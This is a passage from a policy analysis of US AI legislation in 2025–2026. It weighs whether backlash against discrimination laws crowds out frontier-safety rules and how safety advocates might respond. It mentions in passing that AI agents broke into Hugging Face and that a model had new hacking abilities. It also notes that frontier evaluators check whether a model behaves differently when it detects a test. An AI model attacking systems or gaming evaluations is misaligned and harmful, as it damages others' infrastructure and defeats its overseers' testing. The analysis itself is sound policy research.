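| Whistleblower protection | No | Yes | Yes |

The frontier provisions cover almost the same few companies in all three states, so the number of firms cannot explain why Illinois demanded so much more than Connecticut. Bundling could explain it, since Connecticut's law is the only one that combines frontier provisions with rules on hiring and chatbots, and it has the mildest frontier duties. Legislators already defending those other rules may not have wanted another fight with the laboratories. They may also have seen little need to repeat disclosures that California already required. A single bundled law is not enough evidence to tell whether bundling made the difference.

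The contrast between New York and Illinois is more informative, because both bills dealt only with frontier developers and both asked for more than SB 53. Hochul removed a ban that could have kept a product off the market, while Pritzker signed a requirement to pay for an inspection. Two leading laboratories also supported the Illinois bill, and the state acted after Anthropic had announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, cited those abilities as an argument for it. Any of these differences could have mattered. The backlash against harm-based rules explains the contrast poorly, since it had gone further by the time Illinois passed the stricter law.

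## Does the backlash crowd out frontier rules or clear room for them?

Colorado repealed its discrimination law in May 2026, and Illinois passed the strictest state frontier law in July. This sequence is consistent with the backlash having cleared room for frontier rules, had no effect on them, or even crowded them out, if Illinois would have gone further without it. Identifying the ways a backlash could affect a frontier bill would help distinguish these explanations, because each should leave different evidence.

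### Routes to crowding out

Opponents can bring down frontier provisions by attacking harm-based provisions in the same legal instrument. If this happens, the frontier provisions should disappear without anyone arguing against them, while frontier rules in separate statutes should survive the same opponents. President Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order is the closest example, although his administration also complained about government control over AI development, which is an argument against the order's frontier provisions. The EU's AI Act also combined both kinds of provision, but its duties for AI models survived.

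Sharing a label with discrimination rules can hurt frontier rules even when the two have no text in common. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus 2025) describes a belief among some Republicans that "AI safety" is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April 2025, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas accused an AI policy nonprofit of backing safety standards that matched what he called "Biden-era censorship" on race and gender. If the label is harming frontier rules, we would expect critics to use such language even against bills that don't mention discrimination, and Republican support for those bills to fall when they do.

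Cruz's remark is some evidence of this, but the White House didn't use that language in its memo against Utah's frontier bill. An institution can also try to drop the label, as the UK's AI Safety Institute did in 2025 when it became the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This may have protected its work on severe risks, though Kraus counts the change as part of a wider retreat from caution about AI.

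The backlash can also crowd out frontier rules less visibly, by using up legislative time. A legislature busy repairing one AI law has less time for another, so one would expect frontier bills to die without a vote in the sessions when a harm-based law takes up the most time. Colorado spent three sessions trying to amend its act, but nobody knows whether its legislators would otherwise have written a frontier law.

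In Congress, committees compete for control of AI policy. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker in January 2027, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against the panel to protect their own jurisdictions. A bill that covers both hiring and catastrophic risk could involve more of these committees than one that covers only catastrophic risk, giving more people a chance to delay it.

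Opponents who have already organised can also fight the next bill with little extra effort. The best evidence of this would be a coalition that formed to fight a hiring law and later spent money against a frontier law. Opponents of New York's bill did warn that it would harm start-ups, as opponents of Colorado's act had. But these organisations are often permanent lobbies. The trade group CCIA fought both Connecticut's broad act and Illinois's audits, and it would probably have opposed the audits even if Colorado had never passed a law.

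### Routes to clearing room

Legislators who give up on a broad bill may still want to show voters that they have done something about AI. If so, some of the people who rejected the costly bill should support a frontier bill soon afterwards. California in 2025 is weak evidence for this. Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the frontier bill, two weeks before he vetoed SB 7, the workplace bill, so that veto can't have helped SB 53 pass. AB 1018, the broader discrimination bill, had stalled earlier that September and could have helped. But SB 53 grew out of Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047 and the experts' report that followed, not out of a fight over discrimination.

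Companies may accept a light rule to avoid a heavy one. If they were backing frontier bills to avoid harm-based rules, we would expect them to mention those rules in their endorsements. AI companies have made such bargains, but usually to avoid stricter or conflicting frontier rules. Tech:NYC, for example, asked for a New York law closer to California's.

Federal action created a similar incentive in 2026. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that a proposed federal system for vetting models had some in the industry "yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation". This preference for one form of AI oversight over another can be explained without a fight over hiring software.

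Legislators, lobbyists and journalists also have more attention for other issues once a long fight ends. Frontier bills should then become more common in places that have just finished a fight over discrimination rules than in places that never had one. Colorado is the obvious place to test this, but its regular session ended in the same month as the repeal, so its legislators will get their first good opportunity to take up a frontier bill in January 2027.

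Lawmakers may use any time the backlash frees up for something other than frontier rules. A May 2026 article in National Law Review predicted that Congress would concentrate on narrow bills about subjects such as child safety, transparency, fraud and the government's own use of AI. A bill to protect minors from chatbots had just cleared a Senate committee.

### The cases compared

In this table, a cut includes a veto, a delay or the removal of major duties before a bill passed. The fourth column shows whether each decision came before Anthropic announced Mythos, its model with new hacking abilities, in April 2026.

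| Case | Harm-based rule cut? | Frontier rule cut in the same instrument or soon after? | Before or after Mythos? | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2024 | No | Yes, SB 1047 vetoed | Before | Strict duties, opposition from laboratories |
| Biden's order, January 2025 | Yes | Yes, in the same document | Before | Trump's promise to cancel it, dislike of federal control |
| California, autumn 2025 | Yes | No, SB 53 signed | Before | SB 53 much lighter than SB 1047 |
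| New York, December 2025 | No | Yes, release ban and largest fines removed | Before | Lobbying, wish to match SB 53 |
| Utah, early 2026 | No | Yes, HB 286 died | Before | White House opposition to state rules on developers |
| Connecticut, 2026 | Yes, before passage | No, small frontier section passed | Frontier section drafted by early April | Mild frontier duties, popular rules for children |
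| Colorado, May 2026 | Yes | No frontier rule to cut | Work group's draft before, repeal after | Lawsuit, federal pressure, deadline |
| EU, July 2026 | Yes, delayed | No | Proposal before, final text after | Missing standards for high-risk systems, working code for models |
| House bills, June and July 2026 | Mostly no | Would replace state rules with federal ones | After | Bargain between sponsors, Mythos |
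| Illinois, July 2026 | No | No, audit duty added | After | Support from laboratories, Mythos |
| California, September 2026 | Mixed: AB 1018 died, SB 947 signed | No, two laws on AI auditors signed | After | Hugging Face attack, the governor's ambitions |

Eight of these eleven cases allow a rough comparison. It leaves out Colorado, which had no frontier rule to lose; the House bills, which haven't passed; and California in 2026, where the harm-based results were mixed. Frontier rules lost ground in one of the four cases where harm-based rules were cut back (Trump's revocation of Biden's order) and in three of the four where they weren't (California in 2024, New York and Utah).

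So frontier rules did better where harm-based rules had been cut, the opposite of what crowding out predicts. But a split at least this favourable to clearing room would occur about 24 percent of the time if the four losses were distributed at random among the eight cases. New York weakened its bill but still enacted it, and counting that as a success narrows the gap to one loss in four where harm-based rules had been cut and two in four where they had not.

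A more serious problem is that the table only covers spillover within a single jurisdiction, while a backlash against one state's law can affect another state through the federal government. Trump's December 2025 order criticised Colorado's act by name, and the White House opposed Utah's bill two months later. The table lists Utah as a loss without a harm-based cut, but it may be the best example of crowding out among the states. However, the White House had another reason to oppose the bill, since it objected to states regulating AI developers at all.

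### What experiments have tested

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning what people read. To test the effect directly, researchers could tell some participants about a costly discrimination law, then ask everyone whether they support a frontier law. No published experiment appears to have done this. The closest research on AI tests the reverse, whether talk of catastrophe makes people care less about present harms.

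Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Each treatment group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The control group read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

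Headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 points in the third. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The second study gave the best evidence that the headlines distracted from these harms, reducing their rated impact by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But this result narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment (P = 0.051), and the third study found a small, insignificant increase.

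These results concern attitudes, not laws. The participants read about risks, so the experiments don't show how they would react to news about compliance costs or a repealed law. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the findings also don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Still, the findings are evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of concern about AI, so that more worry about one risk must mean less about another. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, similarly finds that attention to immediate harms has persisted or grown alongside talk of existential risk.

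*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a study by campaigners, tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents. Risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, while existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The study argues that concern about everyday problems can create demand for structural rules on AI. Attention to present harms would then help broader rules, but the study compared messages and did not measure whether one kind of law leads to another.

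Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August 2026, in which participants recorded their reactions to messages about AI. A message that moved from current problems to the Hugging Face attack and then to future catastrophe worked with both conservative and liberal men and women. The current problems were jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy. They did not include discrimination, so the result doesn't show that a campaign against biased hiring software would help frontier rules. Focus groups also can't show how the wider public would respond.

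#### Lessons from climate policy

Research on climate policy provides better evidence about bundling. In *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization*, Marshall, Anderson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,521 American adults in 2021, half of them liberal and half conservative. The control group rated four climate policies, including a carbon tax and a clean electricity standard. Four other groups rated the same policies with an added provision on social justice, economic redistribution, infrastructure or a pause in new environmental regulations.

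None of the combinations increased support. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support), adding social justice reduced average support by 0.05, and adding the pause in regulation reduced it by 0.08. The other two additions made no significant difference. Social justice provisions lowered support among conservatives and the pause lowered it among liberals, but neither raised support in the other group.

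The social justice provision is the closest parallel to discrimination rules attached to a frontier bill. One version of the provision created a commission to monitor effects on women and racial minorities, and another reserved a share of infrastructure contracts for businesses owned by women or minorities. The researchers removed party labels, so conservatives were reacting to the policies' content.

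But AI discrimination rules may be more or less popular than these provisions, and the experiment tested combined policies rather than the aftermath of a failed one. Its results also conflict with an earlier experiment, *Combining climate economic and social policy builds public support for climate action* (2020). According to Marshall and colleagues, that experiment found that some progressive economic policies raised Democrats' support for a climate package without reducing Republicans'. Which policies a sponsor adds to a bill may therefore matter more than whether the sponsor adds any.

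Climate researchers have also studied a different kind of crowding out, in which taking one action makes people less interested in another. Raimi (2022) reports that such effects are often small and not inevitable. If this applied to AI, passing a hiring law would make voters feel that the problem was being handled, and repealing it would revive their demand for action. Evidence of this effect would therefore support the view that a repeal clears room for frontier rules, rather than the view that the backlash spreads to them.

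#### Ideology and public support

Two other surveys suggest that the partisan label has not spread far among voters. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical AI policies. Each policy emphasised either safety or innovation, relied on either government or companies, and operated either nationally or internationally. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy if it emphasised safety. The preference was similar for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and left-right ideology didn't affect it.

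Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to investigate why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue. If voters haven't divided over AI rules by party, attacking a frontier bill with a label taken from the dispute over discrimination law should do less damage. But neither survey showed participants a politician attacking a real bill as "woke". Lundgren and Tallberg's result on ideology also combines seven countries, so it may understate divisions among Americans.

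### Mythos, the Hugging Face attack and the White House

The main rival explanation is that politicians wanted frontier rules in 2026 because AI systems had begun to do alarming things, and that they would have wanted these rules even if Colorado had never regulated hiring software.

The change in the White House was especially large. Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" at an international AI summit in Paris in 2025. That July, the administration's AI Action Plan warned against smothering AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage". Kraus attributes the wider international retreat from safety to several causes, including the Trump administration, competition with China, industry lobbying and AI's commercial success. He notes that France, Germany and Italy opposed binding EU rules on general-purpose models in late 2023. Colorado had not yet passed its act, so at least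 some of the early hostility to frontier rules was unrelated to the backlash against that act.

The administration's position had changed little by early 2026. The Justice Department set up its task force against state AI laws in January, the White House opposed Utah's bill in February, and in March it asked Congress for a light national standard. Anthropic announced Mythos in April. According to National Law Review, reports in early May suggested that the administration was considering a requirement that companies get government clearance before releasing certain frontier models. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared it to the Food and Drug Administration's reviews.

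The order that followed was milder. Cameron (2026) reported on 2 June in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that it asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Bullock describes the programme as voluntary and led by the National Security Agency.

Ten days later, the administration acted far more forcefully, using export controls to forbid Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. According to Bullock, this in practice required Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock saw this as proof that Congress needed to write proper rules, since the government had used powers not designed for AI and had given the company no due process.

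All of this came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so the attack cannot explain the start of the shift, though it may have helped sustain it. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on controls and audits for frontier models. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

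Trump also signed an executive order that day, but Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that it imposes no duties on private companies. The order mainly directs federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and starts work on a legal definition of the term.

The companies that signed the accord later agreed, on 3 December, to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The administration may also have gone beyond voluntary promises. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) describes an unpublished federal framework as a "de facto" licensing system for AI models.

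The White House moved from dismissing catastrophic risk to reviewing models before release, though it did not support strict state laws. It remained hostile to discrimination rules. In July the Federal Trade Commission was still arguing that federal law could override rules like Colorado's. That the administration changed its position on one kind of rule but not the other fits the independence view.

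#### What the shocks can explain

Mythos and the Hugging Face attack explain later decisions on frontier rules better than earlier ones. They came too late to explain why states began passing frontier laws, because California enacted SB 53 and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in 2025, or why the European Commission left the model duties alone in its November 2025 proposal. Four of the five decisions in the table that clearly came before Mythos went against frontier rules. After Mythos, Illinois added audits, California passed its auditor laws, and two House members proposed the strictest federal framework so far.

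Colorado's repeal came within weeks of the Mythos announcement, so the dates alone can't separate their effects. If the backlash cleared room for frontier rules, those rules should have advanced most in places that had just dropped a harm-based rule, but Illinois, where new rules appeared, had not dropped one. Sponsors' explanations also point to Mythos. Trahan said it motivated her to support the House draft, and Daniel Didech cited it in Illinois. Politicians do not always give their real reasons, but no sponsor in the table is known to have cited Colorado's repeal.

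Public opinion may have changed less than politicians' positions. Lundgren and Tallberg found strong support for regulation in December 2025. The Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence*, published in January 2026, also found that most Americans wanted robust rules and penalties for AI companies that cause harm.

*The AI Safety Majority*, a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 59 to 78 percent supported oversight of advanced AI, depending on the wording. It also found that 86 percent, including 83 percent of Republicans, wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. That figure may be high partly because the question asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, which tends to encourage agreement.

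These polls used different questions, so they can't show how much support rose after Mythos, but they do show that many voters wanted AI regulation before Mythos. Mythos may have mattered mainly because it gave politicians, particularly in the White House, a national security reason to do something much of the public already supported.

### The limits of eleven cases

The EU postponed its high-risk rules without postponing its rules for general-purpose AI models, so a retreat on one does not always bring a retreat on the other. But the revocation of Biden's order ended its frontier and equity provisions together. These cases are too few to establish how often the two retreats happen together.

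The evidence is weak because only four cases combined a harm-based cut with a frontier rule that someone could have cut. The frontier rule fell in one of them. If such cuts brought down the frontier rule half the time, four independent cases would still produce one loss or none about 31 percent of the time. If the true rate were 75 percent, that result would appear only about 5 percent of the time. The evidence therefore counts against very frequent crowding out but not against a moderate amount.

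Even this calculation is too generous, because the cases are not independent. New York, Illinois and the House sponsors copied parts of SB 53, and Utah's bill closely resembled it. If Newsom had vetoed SB 53, several rows of the table might have changed together. Opponents also learn from other places. A trade group can reuse its arguments, and one letter from the White House can discourage legislators in many states.

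The table also includes only proposals that attracted attention. If a legislator saw what happened in Colorado and decided not to write a frontier bill, the backlash crowded out a bill that the table would not show. The backlash may also have cleared room for frontier rules by leading a legislator to write a frontier bill instead of a discrimination bill. Interviews with legislators and their staff could reveal some of these decisions, particularly if researchers asked which bills the legislators had considered and dropped.

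New cases are likely in 2027, when many state legislatures return and Democrats take full control of six more state governments. If those six states pass both kinds of rule, the results will be hard to interpret because the change in party control could explain both. A state where party control did not change would be more informative if its legislators had recently abandoned a discrimination bill and then had to vote on a frontier bill by itself.

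## Should AI safety advocates keep their distance from costly harm-based bills?

AI safety advocates, meaning people and groups who work mainly on catastrophic risk, have to decide how to treat discrimination bills that other people write. They may share the blame for a bill's costs if they support it, but they may lose allies who could help pass a frontier bill if they avoid it. The evidence on whether backlash against discrimination bills spreads to frontier bills is too limited to show which choice is better.

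### The case for distance

Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, has argued in several essays that safety advocates should keep their distance from such bills. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) describes how they ended up with awkward allies. In Europe, they mainly wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose models. When the act came close to failing, they defended it alongside a broad civil society coalition whose demands were unpopular with industry and right-wing parties. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, and Leicht thought critics could easily portray such allies as protecting their own jobs from AI.

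He went further in February 2025 in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, where he warned against "politically poisoned wins", including support for broad state AI bills. If a clause in one of these bills drove away a few start-ups, opponents could blame the safety movement, even if the movement cared about a different clause. He suggested that the movement might even publicly distance itself from such bills.

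His argument assumes that voters and legislators don't tell AI rules apart, and that opponents blame a bill's unpopular costs on everyone who backed it. It also assumes that advocates have limited political capital, meaning influence they can use to win politicians' support, and that harm-based bills do little about catastrophic risk, so supporting them brings no gain to make up for the damage.

Dean Ball, who writes a newsletter on AI policy and later worked in the Trump administration, attacked the bills on their merits. *The EU AI Act is Coming to America* (Ball, 2025) listed a dozen states, including Texas and Oklahoma, that were considering laws like Colorado's. It showed that Virginia's bill shared some wording with the EU's act, such as an exemption for tools that perform "a narrow procedural task". Ball thought the benefits were too modest to justify compliance costs of 5 to 17 percent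 of companies' AI spending, and he preferred to enforce existing civil rights law after harm occurred.

The cost figure comes from the CEPS estimates for high-risk systems, so it is too high for AI spending as a whole. Ball's evidence on benefits is also incomplete. He cites a *Washington Post* survey that found eight false arrests due to facial recognition, but a count of known errors is weak evidence about hiring, where rejected applicants often don't know that software judged them. He also points out that companies often discover discrimination by testing their systems. That is a reason to require testing, as Colorado's act in effect did.

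### Who mixes up the two kinds of rule

Opponents of state regulation sometimes treat all AI rules as one problem. The Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank, cited a count of 726 pending state bills and gave as consecutive examples an Illinois bill on safety incidents and a Hawaii bill on algorithmic discrimination. American Affairs' *Beyond Safetyism* (2025) traces conservative hostility toward AI regulation to a wider dislike of "safetyism" under President Biden, which it connects with the pandemic. People who object to caution in general have little reason to distinguish a law on AI in hiring from one on AI and biological weapons.

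Legislators seem to distinguish more carefully between AI bills when they vote. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that modest state bills close to existing industry practice became law while the strictest ones failed. Party control also predicts less than the "woke" label suggests. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that about 61 percent of states under full Republican control and 69 percent of those under full Democratic control had enacted AI laws that year. This count includes every kind of AI law, so it shows that Republicans will regulate AI but doesn't show that they will accept frontier rules.

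Voters probably distinguish less between harm-based bills and frontier rules. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) argues that caring a lot about AI no longer goes with knowing a lot about it. But confusion could help frontier rules as easily as hurt them, because a voter who distrusts AI and cannot tell the bills apart may support both. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* cites a poll in which only 26 percent of voters viewed AI positively, and reports that Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to be more concerned than excited about it. The confusion hurts frontier rules only if voters generalise from stories about the cost of regulation rather than from their distrust of AI.

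### Blame and political capital

Ball traces the discrimination bills to academics, activists, the Biden administration and the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that ran a working group for state legislators. He does not name AI safety groups. But he held the forum partly responsible even though it denied any involvement in the bills, because legislators on the working group's steering committee had introduced many of them. A safety group that had openly endorsed the bills would have been an easier target, so distance probably gives some protection from blame.

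Keeping their distance gives safety advocates much less protection from opponents who dislike frontier rules themselves. Utah's HB 286 had a Republican author and no discrimination provisions, and the White House still opposed it. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, points out that much of the industry fought SB 1047 "with all their might" although the bill covered only a very narrow class of models. Leicht thinks SB 1047 left behind opponents who will organise faster next time. Much of the safety movement's political trouble therefore came from its own bills.

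Leicht's argument that voter attention is scarce is stronger. In polls from early 2025, people supported AI safety rules but rarely ranked the subject among their priorities, so politicians had little to gain from it. A bill on such a subject can still pass quietly with support from both parties, but he thinks it has to impose little cost, or one party will see an advantage in attacking it.

Events have since weakened part of this argument. In late 2025, Leicht saw no obvious way for frontier safety to become more important to voters and doubted that accidents would be enough. Then Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and politicians of both parties began proposing frontier rules. Leicht underestimated how quickly the politics could change, but the bills that benefited most, such as Illinois's SB 315, dealt only with frontier developers, which fits his advice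 to keep frontier bills narrow.

### What hiring rules could do for frontier safety

A law that makes employers test their hiring software does almost nothing directly about catastrophic risk. Its defenders can argue that it helps indirectly by creating paying customers for AI auditors and giving regulators practice. Auditors learn how to get records from reluctant companies and stay independent of their clients, while regulators learn which documents to request and how companies evade rules. California's registry of AI auditors could bring some of this experience together, since it isn't limited to one kind of AI system.

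Technical skills transfer less well. An auditor looking for bias might compare how often a tool selects men and women, whereas a frontier evaluator has to find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. New York City passed its law on audits of hiring tools in 2021, yet opponents of Illinois's bill still complained in 2026 that there were no certified auditors for frontier safety. The city's law may also have given auditors little practice. Ball reports that advocates criticised it for letting employers avoid it with a cursory human review of the software's recommendations.

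The indirect benefit therefore depends on the most expensive parts of a harm-based law. Colorado's 2024 act would have produced thousands of impact assessments if enough employers had used covered tools. The replacement mainly requires notices, explanations and human reviews. Regulators learn something about enforcement from these requirements, but they create little work for people who test AI systems.

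### A shared opponent and wary allies

Civil rights and AI safety groups often face the same lobbyists. *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, a 2024 Transformer article by a self-described member of the safety community, reports that Meta alone had thirty lobbyists working on AI. It also cites a finding by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, that two-thirds of European Parliament members' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry and trade associations. Both camps supported the EU's AI Act and President Biden's AI order, and the article argues that companies benefit when the two sides fight each other.

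As an example, it cites Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, who urged people to focus on current problems rather than "speculative future risks". He may have believed this, so the remark doesn't prove that Meta wanted to divide its critics. But a company that opposes strict rules of both kinds gains if each group of advocates tells legislators that the other's concerns are a distraction.

Industry has been less united since then. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois audits that trade groups opposed. Safety advocates can therefore sometimes win support from the companies they want to regulate, which civil rights groups can rarely do when a bill covers nearly every employer.

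Civil rights groups also have reason to be wary of safety advocates. The AI Now Institute argues that talk of existential risk often drew attention away from present harms and strengthened the government's ties with AI companies, because most of the resulting measures were voluntary and industry-led. State frontier laws partly address this complaint by imposing binding duties, but California's law mostly requires laboratories to disclose and follow policies they write themselves.

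The defeat of the ten-year moratorium is the best example of a broad coalition winning. *American Affairs* credits opposition from social conservatives and defenders of states' rights. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* credits genuine popular opposition, which reached senators through figures such as the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon. Neither account gives the main credit to an alliance between civil rights and AI safety groups, though both had reason to oppose the moratorium.

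Leicht argues that such coalitions can block a proposal more easily than they can pass one. A ban on all state AI laws threatened every group's preferred bill, so opponents didn't have to agree on anything else. A group worried about children has no similar reason to defend a clause on cyberattacks. He is probably right about this, but it supports forming temporary alliances against common threats rather than avoiding alliances altogether.

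### Opposing the bills or staying silent

A safety group that openly opposed a discrimination bill could show sceptical Republicans that it doesn't favour every AI regulation. Leicht's *The Devil You Know* recommends that the safety movement carefully mend relations with the "tech right", the technology investors and executives allied with President Trump, and prove its detractors wrong in the process. Opposing a costly bill would be one way to prove them wrong.

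Safety advocates who distanced themselves from these bills would lose a lot of support, particularly among Democrats. Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's major frontier bills, voted in committee for AB 1018, the state's broad discrimination bill. A safety group that campaigned against AB 1018 would have been attacking a bill its most important ally supported. No prominent safety organisation appears to have taken this approach. Ball comes closest, because he opposes discrimination bills and wants a federal law on frontier transparency, but even Leicht doesn't count him as an orthodox safety advocate.

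Silence is easier and much more common. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI Safety Needs a Different Kind of Movement*, claims that almost no major AI safety organisation has worked on coalition-building. Staying silent saves staff time and lets a group avoid responsibility for duties it did not write. A group loses especially little by staying silent when a bill isn't moving. In June 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would let individuals sue over algorithmic discrimination, as introduced.

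Safety advocates who stay silent on discrimination bills can look indifferent to discrimination. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes a complaint that people focus on extinction partly because they don't care enough about harms to minority groups. A safety organisation can reduce this suspicion by saying that discrimination is a serious problem outside its expertise.

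### Supporting cheaper versions

Advocates could also support a harm-based bill on condition that its sponsors make it cheaper to comply with, for example by exempting small firms or limiting it to decisions with serious consequences. Opponents would then have fewer sympathetic businesses to point to, and people would still get some protection. Even Ball, in *On AI and Children*, supports harm-based rules that would require large AI companies to detect or verify users' ages, restrict content for minors and offer parental controls.

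Unions and consumer groups have more experience with this approach than AI safety groups do. California's labour federation sponsored SB 947, the narrower bill on automated firing. In Colorado, Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology was willing to accept the failed 2025 rewrite even though it gave industry most of what industry wanted.

A cheaper version of a harm-based bill may remove the protection itself. *Why Colorado needs accountability and transparency in AI decision making* (Johnson and Jorgensen, 2026), a column published during the final debate over Colorado's replacement law, compares AI with chemotherapy, which can shrink a tumour but also damages healthy cells. It argues that AI's benefits don't remove the need to recognise risks such as discrimination. Colorado kept some transparency but dropped the duty to prevent discrimination. If a safety group endorsed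 such a compromise, businesses could blame it for the remaining costs and civil rights groups could blame it for the lost duty.

Concessions also don't guarantee that opponents will relent, as the failure of AB 1018 showed. They make most sense when a sponsor can reduce a bill's costs without removing its core provision, and when some opponents have promised to stop fighting the bill in return.

### Joint campaigns

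In a joint campaign, safety groups work with people who have other concerns about AI. Several broad coalitions tried this or something close to it in 2026. *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech* (Macias, 2026) reports that the Alliance for a Better Future, launched in March, campaigns on risks to children and workers. Alex McCoy, head of left coalition at the political advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer for *The AI safety movement needs normies* that people's worries about present problems do not mean "that they don't believe in Skynet", the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. The article argues that concerns such as jobs could help get existential risk onto the political agenda.

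These campaigns mostly concern children and jobs, so they provide little evidence about an alliance over discrimination law. Child safety is also a much easier cause to share with Republicans than discrimination law is. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* finds that child-safety and frontier-risk advocates share some goals but in other cases can do little for each other. For example, a requirement to test models before release could serve both groups, but age checks don't address models that help with cyberattacks.

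In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht doubts that safety groups' larger partners would protect frontier provisions. Leicht imagines a popular child safety bill with a frontier clause attached. The super PAC Leading the Future, which started with $100 million, might be unable to stop the whole bill but could pressure legislators to drop that clause. Safety groups would then have to hope that their partners would risk the bill to save the clause. Connecticut's SB 5 is a counterexample, because its frontier section passed alongside rules for children and employers. But that section required little of developers, so its passage is only weak evidence against Leicht's prediction.

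He also worries that a mass movement would be slow to change its demands. If safety advocates had built one around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, its main demand would now be obsolete. Members might also care more about jobs, bias or the environment and gradually shift the movement towards those issues. He prefers narrow groups such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on AI-made child abuse imagery.

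Broad movements can also attract dangerous people. The jasmi.news article describes an Indiana councilman who approved a data centre and later woke to gunshots at his home and a note opposing data centres. Safety groups are not responsible for such attacks, but opponents could use them against anyone in the same campaign. Some safety advocates accept that risk. In a forum discussion of big-tent protests, one participant said that most people they had talked to wanted to use other concerns about AI to build support for shared policies. Another feared that alliances between people with different aims would backfire.

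### Trading preemption for a federal frontier law

The most ambitious option is for safety advocates to accept limits on state AI laws in exchange for a federal law on frontier AI. Ball and Leicht both proposed such trades in autumn 2025, but the 2026 bills contained different ones.

| Proposal | Federal duties on AI developers | State laws displaced |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's draft, 2025 | Publish how they handle frontier risks and how they intend their models to behave | New laws aimed at developers on pricing, discrimination, disclosure and mental health, for three years |
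| Leicht's outline, 2025 | At least light testing before release, or basic rules for whole companies | Frontier laws and some others, not fully specified |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Published frameworks and outside audits | Laws specifically on model development, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Stricter audits and possible emergency suspension | Rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date |

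Ball, in *Be It Enacted*, presents his disclosure duties as a modest burden on companies in exchange for three years of preemption. Discrimination would remain illegal under general civil rights laws, but states could not pass new laws that made developers change their systems to prevent it. Leicht wanted more for the safety side, because a federal copy of SB 53 would add little to what California already required. In exchange, safety groups would have to keep other harm-based provisions out of the deal.

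Both trades would have involved giving up some discrimination law. The sponsors of the 2026 bills instead proposed to displace the state frontier laws, and said that states could keep regulating AI in hiring and housing. Safety advocates would therefore have given up mostly their own state laws, though lawyers such as Bullock doubted that the June draft spared the hiring and housing laws.

Accepting preemption of state laws in exchange for federal safety rules could bring duties that the federal government can enforce better than any state. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress does not typically preempt state laws without a federal replacement, so such a trade would fit its usual practice. The main danger is that preemption takes effect before the replacement is ready. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) critiqued a federal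 proposal from OpenAI and found that the proposal specified preemption far more fully than the measurements, thresholds and assessors on which the safety rules would depend.

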